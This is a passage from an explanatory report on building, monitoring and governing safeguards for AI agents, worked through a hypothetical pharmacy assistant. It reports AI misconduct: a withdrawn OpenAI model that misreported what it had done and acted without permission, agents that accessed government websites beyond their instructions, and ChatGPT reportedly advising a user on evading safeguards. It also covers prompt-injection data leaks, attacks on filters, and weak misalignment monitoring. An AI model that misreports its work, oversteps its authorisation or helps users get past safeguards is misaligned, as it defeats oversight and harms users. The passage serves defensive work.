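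Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic mistake was letting agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Aim sells protection for AI agents, but its diagnosis matches the British assessment. Copilot could read an outsider's e-mail alongside everything the employee could open. Under David C's recommended rule, it would have lost access to the private files as soon as it read the e-mail.

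Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents and controlling access based on where content came from. They mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Copilot may then miss useful information in those messages, a loss of flexibility that CaMeL's users also accept.

In June 2026, Microsoft acknowledged another chain of flaws in Copilot, called SearchLeak, that could have exposed e-mails and files after a single click. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical, although its score on the standard severity scale was only 6.5.

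### What remains for filters

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its owner would not want. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, distinguishes an agent's permissions from its purpose. The pharmacy's assistant is allowed to open a customer's record and write messages, so its permissions also allow it to guess at a diagnosis from her prescriptions and include it in a letter it writes her for an insurer.

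Copty and colleagues gave a classifier a structured description of each agent's purpose and asked it to sort requests into four groups: legitimate, outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attack. On 887 examples covering 35 agents, the description raised the average F1 score from 45 to 79 percent. The improvement was largest for requests outside the agent's role, which the classifier almost always misclassified without the description. The classifier is still a filter, and with an F1 score of 79 percent it would make many mistakes.

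Limits on tools also don't prevent harm from the text an assistant produces. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a planted document that produces a misleading summary. If the pharmacy's assistant reads a malicious web page about painkillers and repeats the dose it gives, the assistant has not misused any tool. The label on the dose could help a little, because the product could use it to block dosing advice from any source except the official leaflet.

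Harmful replies often involve no attacker and no outside text to label. The model may get a dose wrong, or answer a despairing customer in a way that encourages an overdose. The refund limit, the sandbox and the record permissions would not stop such a reply from reaching the customer, even if they all worked as intended. The pharmacy still needs an output filter or a person who reads the reply before the customer does.

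## What happens after a filter raises an alarm

When a customer writes that she wants to die, flagging her message doesn't make her safer unless a person or another part of the product acts on the flag. The filter can stop a harmful reply, but it can't phone her or call an ambulance.

### From a flag to a response

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant at 11 p.m. that she plans to take an overdose. A full response has seven steps, and each can fail in a different way.

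| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The input filter gives her message a high score for self-harm | The score falls below the threshold |
| Automatic action | The software shows a crisis line number and opens an urgent case | The software only records the score |
| Triage | The software puts her case ahead of routine flags | Her case waits behind hundreds of false alarms |
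| Human review | The on-call pharmacist reads the whole conversation | Nobody is on duty |
| Decision | The pharmacist follows a written rule about when to call for help | The rule requires approval from a manager who is asleep |
| Contact | The pharmacist phones her, and calls the emergency services if she is in immediate danger | The pharmacy has no phone number or address for her |
| Correction | Staff find out what slowed the response and fix it | Staff close the case and change nothing |

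If each of the first six steps works 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, help reaches her in about 74 percent of cases ($0.95^6$). Improving the filter from 95 to 99 percent would raise that only to about 77 percent, so the pharmacy may gain more by hiring someone for the night shift.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, describes part of what happens after ChatGPT conversations are flagged. When the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

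### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published that description on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that the chatbot encouraged him and that its design was defective.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although they could do so and already blocked requests for copyrighted text. The complaint adds that an image Adam uploaded on the day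 he died scored 0 percent for self-harm, despite his earlier messages.

If the complaint is right about the image, a better filter might have helped, particularly one that judged the image together with the earlier conversation. It would not have helped with the 377 messages, because the software had already flagged them. Lowering the threshold would only have added more flags to those that had led to nothing. Counting flags per account would have been more useful. If a program had alerted a reviewer whenever an account collected ten self-harm flags in a week, Adam's account would have triggered an alert between December and April.

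The complaint also criticises OpenAI's instructions to the model for such conversations. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". Part of this is defensible, because a flat refusal could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But a product can alert a human reviewer while the conversation continues.

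Hendrix (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its systems "can fall short". In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The two sides' figures are compatible, because ChatGPT could have suggested help 100 times without anyone at OpenAI learning that he needed it. When an automatic suggestion has failed many times, there is little reason to expect the next one to work.

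The case is still in court. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

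### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated alerting the police and decided against it, according to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI banned the account, and she later opened another.

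OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the account and did not alert the police. It is less clear who made that decision and against what advice. The government of British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that its leadership refused. It also argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court had tested these allegations when the province filed its suit (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Even if they are true, it is uncertain what the police could have done with a report eight months before the attack.

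OpenAI published its "imminent threat" threshold two months after the ban, so reviewers in June may have worked from different wording. An imminent threat is hard to establish when someone describes violence without naming a date or a target.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI executives met Canadian ministers, who left disappointed by the lack of concrete changes. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, she said the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria for an "imminent and credible risk", and would refer the June account to police if it discovered it today. The Logic reported that OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

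These changes address real gaps, but OpenAI's assurance about the June account is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because OpenAI gave it after the shooting, when everyone knew which account mattered. A rule that catches this account might also send the police to many people who would never hurt anyone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. In court, the company has argued that it had no legal duty to do so. In a motion of 7 December, it said that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The magazine Mother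 Jones, however, reported that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on getting around OpenAI's safeguards.

The evidence may soon be easier to check. On 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations entirely secret, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parties still had to negotiate over the parts about weapons and explosives.

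More than 1,800 separate refusals, if OpenAI's count is accurate, were not an effective response. Each refusal may have been correct, but together they were also evidence about the person making the requests. The ban closed an account without stopping its owner from opening another, and nobody outside OpenAI could follow up because the company told no one else. A fuller response would have included a way to recognise a banned user who returns and show a reviewer the earlier flags.

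### How many flags a team can read

Reviewers can respond only to the flags they have time to read. At the pharmacy, only nine of each day's flags point to real harm. A reviewer who takes three minutes per flag and can read for six hours a day can get through 120 flags daily.

| False positive rate | Flags a day | Reading time a day | Reviewers needed each day | Reading time per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
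| 0.05% | 59 | 3 hours | 1, half the day | 20 minutes |
| 0.5% | 509 | 25 hours | 5 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 3% | about 3,000 | 150 hours | 25 | nearly 17 hours |

Covering seven days a week takes about 40 percent more staff, because each person works only five.

The pharmacy could save money by using four reviewers a day. At the middle rate, they would read 480 of the 509 daily flags, and the 29 left over each day would add up to a backlog of about 870 after a month. If the team read flags in order of arrival, a new one would then wait nearly two days, which is far too long for a customer in crisis.

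Triage reduces this problem by putting the most urgent flags first, but it makes the team depend on a second judgement, usually by another AI system, which can also be wrong. If triage had passed on only self-harm messages that scored above 90 percent, reviewers would have seen 23 of the 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint. That could have been enough if someone had opened the rest of the conversation after seeing the first message. Grouping flags by customer also helps, because reading 20 messages from one person as a single case takes less time than reading 20 separate flags and gives the reviewer a better picture.

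The volume of flags also affects whether the pharmacy can meet its ten-minute limit for serious reactions. If 59 flags arrive evenly over 24 hours, one on-call pharmacist spends about seven minutes of each hour reading them and can usually respond in time. If 509 arrive, each hour's flags take 64 minutes to read, so the pharmacist falls behind during the first hour. The pharmacy would then need a more precise filter, a good triage system or a second pharmacist.

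A service with 1,000 times the pharmacy's traffic would need about 490 reviewers a day even at the lowest false positive rate in the table. A small team like OpenAI's would struggle to review more than a fraction of what its filters might flag.

Reviewing old flags also takes a lot of work. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess, for possible referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year. Rereading a year of the pharmacy's flags would take one person about 180 working days at the lowest rate and more than 1,500 at the middle one.

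### When to tell someone else

If companies responded to these two cases by contacting the police or a family much sooner in future, they would sometimes save lives, but they would also expose private conversations, make wrongful reports and discourage some people from asking for help.

Customers lose some privacy even before anyone makes a report. At the middle false positive rate, a reviewer would receive 500 harmless conversations a day. Many would be about illness, medication or sex, and the customers would probably not expect a stranger to read them. The pharmacy can limit the intrusion by hiding names until a reviewer decides to act and by restricting who may open a case.

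Wrongful reports are common when the danger is rare. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its reviewers identify nine of them and wrongly suspect one in 10,000 of everyone else. They would report 1,009 people to the police, 1,000 of them wrongly. Some of those 1,000 would be novelists or angry teenagers. A visit from armed officers can endanger someone in distress, and so can a call to a child's parents if they are causing the distress.

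A company can compare these harms by estimating three quantities. If $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, $b$ is the benefit of acting when it is real and $c$ is the harm of acting when it is not, acting does more good than harm on average when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose showing a crisis line number does 20 units of good for a customer in danger and 1 unit of harm, mostly annoyance, to anyone else. The pharmacy should then show the number whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 5 percent. If a police visit does 200 units of good when the danger is real and 100 units of harm when it isn't, the pharmacy should request one only when the chance exceeds about 33 percent. For a planned mass shooting, the benefit could be 10,000 units, which would lower the threshold to about 1 percent if the harm of a mistaken visit stayed the same.

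The units are invented, and people will disagree about them, but the formula shows why one threshold cannot suit every response. Each of the 1,009 reports above has about a 0.9 percent chance of being correct, which is close to the break-even point for a mass shooting. A company could justify sending the police to about 1,000 harmless people to report nine dangerous ones, if it thought the police were likely to stop those nine. If the police could do little with such reports, $b$ would be much smaller and the company could not justify making them.

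The formula leaves out how users behave once they learn about the policy. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's customers mention suicidal thoughts each month, and the assistant persuades 40 of them to call a crisis line. If fear of a police visit made half of the 200 keep quiet, about 20 fewer people might call. Flags would also fall by half, and a manager who looked only at the weekly report might think the policy was working.

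OpenAI's December motion gives one example of a user leaving. According to the company, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked newer versions of ChatGPT, which had given her a series of safer answers, and that she would use another AI model. Her use then fell by more than 90 percent. This is one side's account of one person, and she was not simply looking for help, but it suggests that a company that makes its product stricter may lose contact with the users it most needs to notice.

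The pharmacy has many options between an automatic message and a call to the police. A pharmacist can join the conversation and ask the customer whether she is safe. The product can invite customers to name in advance a friend or relative whom the pharmacy may contact in an emergency. These options leave the customer more control, so the pharmacy can use them on weaker evidence. They are less suitable when the threat is to someone else, because the person making the threat could decline them.

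Reviewers need such rules in writing before a case arrives. The rules should specify who can decide at night, and they should let a reviewer who believes someone is about to die act without waiting for a manager's approval. A second person can review the decision the next day, which also shows whether the rule is too strict or too loose.

### When the filter itself fails

Filters sometimes return no verdict. The server may crash, or the filter may exceed the product's time limit. Some guard models need more than a second per turn, so a product with a one-second limit would treat their slower checks as failures. Without a verdict, the product fails open if it lets the traffic through unchecked and fails closed if it stops the traffic.

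Suppose the pharmacy's filter times out on 0.1 percent of exchanges, or 100 a day. If the timeouts are random, failing open would let one harmful exchange through unchecked about every 100 days, while failing closed would block about 100 ordinary customers a day. Failing open looks better on these figures, but they would be wrong if harmful messages were more common during a failure, and an attacker who notices that the filter is down will send more of them. The figures also don't reflect how much worse it is to miss a suicide threat than a wrong refund.

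| Exchange | If the product fails open | If the product fails closed | A better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The pharmacy may pay a fraudster | An honest customer waits for her money | Fail closed and hold the request until the check works again |
| Medicines question | The customer may receive a wrong dose | She gets no answer and may guess | Hold back the model's reply, and show the official leaflet and a pharmacist's phone number |
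| Crisis message | The model's unchecked reply may encourage self-harm | She sees an error message at the worst moment | Hold back the model's reply, show the emergency and crisis line numbers, and alert the on-call pharmacist |

Refunds are the easiest case because the pharmacy can pay them later with little harm. For the other two, the pharmacy needs a prepared response that works without the model or the filter.

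The plan for crisis messages can also fail when the input filter is down, because the software may not recognise that a message is about a crisis. A keyword list can serve as a backup, since it runs almost instantly on the pharmacy's own server. It will miss indirect messages, so error messages, like refusals, should always include the emergency number.

Engineers also need a way to find out when a filter has failed. A product that fails closed usually draws complaints within minutes, while one that fails open can look normal for months. The pharmacy could send the filter a known forbidden message every minute and alert an engineer if the filter doesn't flag it. It should also keep a list of unchecked exchanges and run the filter on them later. This won't prevent the initial harm, but it may reveal a customer who still needs help.

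The review queue can also fail open without anyone noticing. If the on-call pharmacist is asleep or her phone has no signal, flags keep arriving but nobody acts on them. The software should therefore ring a second pharmacist if nobody has opened an urgent case within five minutes, which leaves five minutes to meet the ten-minute limit.

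## Building and maintaining safeguards as software

A filter that worked last month can stop working because the provider updated the model, a programmer rewrote the system prompt, or the company added a tool. The company therefore has to maintain its filter like the rest of its software, with written requirements, tests, version numbers and a way to undo a bad change.

A filter can change even when its classifier stays the same. If the pharmacy moves a threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, edits the filter policy or changes what happens to flagged messages, customers get different results. Each combination of classifier, policy, threshold and action needs its own version number so that the pharmacy can later tell which one let a message through.

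### Requirements and threat models

A filter's requirements should follow from the hazard analysis and be testable. "Block unsafe content" is too vague, but the pharmacy could require its filter to catch 95 percent of a set of replies that encourage self-harm, flag at most 0.05 percent of ordinary exchanges, respond within 200 milliseconds and never block advice to call an ambulance.

In threat modelling, the team lists who might attack the product, what they want, what they can see or change, and which safeguard should stop them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses on its customer-facing agents. Its threat model assumes a malicious user who can send any number of messages and read every reply, but cannot see the system prompt or alter the documents that the agent retrieves. The threat model excludes prompt injections hidden in other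 people's material.

Uber's threat model may be reasonable for an agent that only talks to customers. But the pharmacy's assistant reads e-mail from strangers, so if the pharmacy used the same threat model, it would never test one of the attacks it is most likely to face.

### A filter built around what the agent is for

Uber's filter works mainly from a list of what each agent is supposed to do, whereas most filters work from a list of forbidden content. A language model reads the agent's code, tools, system prompt and product specifications, and drafts a list of the kinds of request the agent should handle. A classifier then reads this list with each message and answers "allow" or "block". It also checks the agent's final reply against a similar list. One copy of the classifier, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, can serve many agents because each agent's list is a separate file.

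Pal and colleagues tested several versions on 2,000 messages and replies for four assistants, which handled office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. About half were acceptable. The rest were attacks or requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking the travel assistant to make a bank transfer.

| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope content blocked | Acceptable content blocked |
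|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of allowed requests and replies | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests and replies | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The forbidden list did badly on out-of-scope requests because nobody can list everything a travel assistant is not for. Using both lists stopped the most unwanted content but more than doubled the false positives. Pal and colleagues judged the revised allowed list the best choice. A bank might reasonably prefer both lists, since a missed attack could harm it more than an annoyed customer would.

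The test somewhat favours the allowed lists, because the researchers labelled the messages using the same lists they gave the classifier. The classifier with only a general description was not given the document that defined the correct answers. The results therefore show how consistently the classifier applied a list, not whether the list was right. The evidence that revising the list helps is stronger, because accuracy also rose from 92.4 to 96 percent when the researchers revised the list using one half of the data and tested it on the other.

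In production, Uber's filter has a false-block rate below 1 percent and a false-allow rate below 2 percent. At the pharmacy, a false-block rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 1,000 wrongly blocked exchanges a day. Uber's software also rejects prompts too long for the filter before they reach the classifier. These prompts made up 2.1 percent of a sample of production traffic. If most of them were legitimate, the length limit blocked more legitimate requests than the classifier did.

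Speed affected Uber's choice of classifier because the company wanted 90 percent of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. The model it chose had a median time of 95 milliseconds, compared with 150 for Qwen3-VL-30B. Uber's model let through 15 percent of a set of general attacks, compared with 7 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B, but Uber accepted this in return for speed and slightly fewer blocked legitimate requests.

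Pal and colleagues also gave AI attackers the exact list of allowed requests. The filter still blocked more than 85 percent of attacks from the most capable attacker. Human attackers could do better, because the attacking models refused to write 17 to 71 percent of first attempts. The filter also judges each message without the earlier conversation and does not inspect the agent's tool calls, so it would not replace the pharmacy's refund checks.

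A filter of this kind could be dangerous at the pharmacy if its staff wrote the list carelessly. In Uber's tests, the filter blocked 92.2 percent of messages that combined an acceptable request with an unacceptable one. Suppose a customer asks about a late order and adds that she wants to die. If the pharmacy's list covered only orders, refunds and medicines, the filter might block her message as outside the assistant's job. The list has to cover messages from people in crisis, with a response prepared for them.

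### Test sets and trial runs

Uber tests each proposed change on three collections of examples, and the change must pass on all three. The first contains clear cases that every version must get right, the second contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the third comes from live traffic. Uber keeps the examples that prompted the change, and near-copies of them, out of the final test because a filter adjusted to fix ten particular mistakes will do well on those ten.

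Live traffic is unlabeled, so at Uber a stronger language model labels examples from it without seeing the filter's verdicts. People then decide the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and check a sample of the cases where the two agree, in case both made the same mistake.

A new version then runs in shadow mode, without blocking anything. If it does well, Uber turns on blocking for a limited share of traffic before extending it to everyone. A person has to approve every activation.

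This last stage can reveal a rise in false positives much sooner than a rise in missed harm. Suppose the pharmacy sends 1 percent of its traffic, or 1,000 exchanges a day, through a new filter. If the false positive rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, the filter will wrongly flag about five exchanges a day instead of one every two days, and staff should notice within a week. But only 10 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily exchanges are harmful, so the new filter will receive one about every ten days. The trial could run for months without showing that the new filter misses more harm than the old one, so staff have to use the test sets to check for that.

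### Retesting and rolling back

Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The pharmacy needs to run them whenever the model, system prompt, tools or filter changes. A new model may word harmful replies in ways the output filter has not encountered. A new system prompt may produce longer replies that exceed the filter's length limit. A new tool may create a hazard that no filter covers.

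Before the pharmacy accepts a new version of the filter, it should read the examples whose verdicts changed, because a higher average can hide new failures. Suppose the old filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful examples and the new one catches 905. The new filter might catch 45 that the old one missed and miss 40 that the old one caught. The score would rise even if most of those 40 were in one language.

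Some faults will appear only after release, so the pharmacy also needs to be able to roll back to the previous version. Uber stores each approved policy as a fixed copy, separate from the software that runs the classifier, and can restore the last good copy without reinstalling anything else. The pharmacy should also record which model, prompt and tools it tested with each filter. If it restores last month's filter but keeps this month's model, it may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

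### Every route to the model

Even a well-tested filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. A product usually has other routes to its model besides the chat window where the team tests it, and the filter can be missing from any of them.

| Route at the pharmacy | How the filter could be missing |
|---|---|
| Phone app | An old version of the app still calls the model directly |
| E-mail | The input filter reads the message but not its attachments |
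| Automatic refill reminders | No customer types a prompt, so nobody thinks to check the output |
| Staff test page | A setting turns the filter off, and a programmer later copies the setting into a public page |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received an alert.

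Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the exercise conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, though the search could have missed some. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without biology classifiers to block misuse.

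The pharmacy can find or prevent such gaps in three ways. It can set the filter to block a particular harmless message, send that message through every route, and check that each one blocks it. It can store the model's access key only in the program that runs the filter, so that other programs cannot call the model directly. And it can compare the number of replies the provider bills for with the number of verdicts the output filter records. If the provider bills for 103,000 replies in a day and the filter recorded 100,000 verdicts, 3,000 replies may have bypassed the filter. Repeated calls and crashes will explain some differences, but a route with thousands of replies and no verdicts is easy to spot.

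Some routes have to run without filters so that researchers can measure a model's full capabilities, and those routes depend on other protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident to the three security-test break-ins that the company disclosed in July. In all four, the Claude models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The test setup should have kept the models off the internet but did not. Anyone who exempts a route from filtering should name the safeguard that replaces the filter and test it too.

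### Logs

Anthropic's investigation also shows how hard it can be to search logs afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It missed records from other tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of a connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

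A log is much easier to search if each entry records the route, the versions of the model and filter, the verdict, the delay and what the product did next. Uber records most of these for every exchange, but keeps the text of messages only for a sample, with restricted access and a deletion date. The pharmacy has to make a similar compromise, because a complete record of customers' questions would help it investigate an overdose but would expose a great deal of medical information if it leaked.

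### What NIST and ETSI recommend

Official guidance covers most of these steps. In the United States, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A) in 2024, which adds advice about AI to NIST's general guide to secure software. It covers building models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying and operating the finished product.

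The European standards body ETSI covers more of a product's life. Its specification TS 104 223 has 13 principles and 72 detailed items, in phases from design to the end of the system's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025 ETSI followed it with a European standard, EN 304 223, under the same title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The standard builds on British and American guidelines and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

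| Step | NIST SP 800-218A | ETSI TS 104 223 | Could a filter satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Consider attacks specific to AI (PW.1.1) | Evaluate threats and manage risks (principle 3) | No; people have to do the analysis |
| Screening | Validate inputs and outputs, and clean or drop those with problems (PW.5.1) | Check and clean data and inputs (principle 5) | Partly, for the text it reads |
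| Testing | Test models for weaknesses and retest them after retraining (PW.8.2) | Test before release, and treat a major update as a new version (principles 9 and 11) | No; the filter itself needs testing |
| Monitoring | Log and analyse inputs and outputs (RV.1.1) | Log activity and look for unexpected behaviour (principle 12) | Partly; its flags reveal some problems |
| Rollback | Decide in advance when to return to an earlier version (RV.2.2) | Control versions and be able to restore a known good state (principle 5) | No |

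The ETSI specification also calls on companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to design it so that people can oversee it. A filter cannot do either, though it can alert a person who has the time and authority to act. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for filters, so a company could follow every step and still run a poor filter, but it would have the records to discover this.

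### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the kind of comparison that regression tests make. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

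Replacing the model was a more direct solution to both faults than adding a filter or a permission check. A filter would have been a poor remedy for either fault, and it could not have recognised a false "I've refunded your order" without the payment record. A permission check could stop some unauthorised actions, but it works less well for an agent with many tools and varied tasks.

OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, so the case is limited evidence of how reliably such tests work. It shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release when a more capable model fails the tests. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

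### What METR concluded about Anthropic's safeguards

Tests before release don't show whether safeguards are what keeps a product from causing harm once people are using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report gives three kinds of reason for this rating: the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that misalignment could cause.

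In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

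The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

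The reason a risk is low matters because that reason can stop applying. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has never paid a fraudulent refund because it has no refund tool. That record is no evidence of how well the filter catches fraudulent e-mails, and it stops being reassuring once the pharmacy adds the tool. Similarly, if Anthropic's models are safe mostly because of what they cannot yet do, each more capable model needs a new argument that it is safe and a new test of the safeguards.

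### What a small company can inherit

A small pharmacy cannot afford all the work that a company like Uber can. It cannot test whether a model would help with biological weapons, protect the model's weights or pay hundreds of people to attack it, but its provider can do these things once for all its customers. A provider can also supply general filters and keep older versions of a model available while customers test the new one. The ETSI specification recommends that developers give this kind of help to the companies that use their models.

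The pharmacy still has to find out which of these protections it receives. After the voting-information test, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive on the developer interface. A pharmacy building on such an interface should ask which filters run by default, then send a few test messages to check.

The provider cannot write the pharmacy's refund rules, decide which records a customer may open, or keep a pharmacist on duty overnight. It also cannot test the pharmacy's own prompts and routes, but this testing can take fairly little staff time. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to write and label each test message, a set of 300 takes 15 hours. Software can rerun the set in minutes after every change, and staff then need to read only the verdicts that changed. A set this small will miss rare errors, but it should catch a broken filter or a threshold that somebody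 set to 5 instead of 0.5.

The process need not delay urgent fixes either. When a regulator withdraws a medicine, the pharmacy can change its filter policy the same day if it runs the 300 tests first and leaves the shadow run for later. It should not skip the tests, because a rule written in a hurry could also block the warning that tells customers to stop taking the medicine.

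## What regulators and courts ask for beyond a filter

A company can show a regulator its filter's test results and a log of what the filter blocked. That evidence is useful, but most laws on AI products also require the company to explain how it chose its safeguards, who can overrule the system, and what staff did when something went wrong.

### When the European rules apply

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which would include the employer's hiring assistant. The pharmacy's assistant probably would not be high-risk if offered in the EU, but it could be if it worked as a medical device or decided which emergency patients needed help first.

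The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start applying that August.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
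| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In the law's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring assistant sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

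### Risk management

Article 9 of the Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*) requires something close to a hazard analysis. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and training. Safety engineers rank safeguards in much the same order.

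A filter log could record how often the hiring assistant tried to send an insulting letter, but the provider would need other evidence to show that it had looked for bias across applicants or considered a safer design before adding a filter. To check for bias, it would need selection rates for each group. The amended Act lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this check, but only when strictly necessary and under tight conditions.

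Article 9 still leaves a lot to the provider. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the article does not specify them.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the pharmacy turned a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk system, it would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to share technical documents and disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

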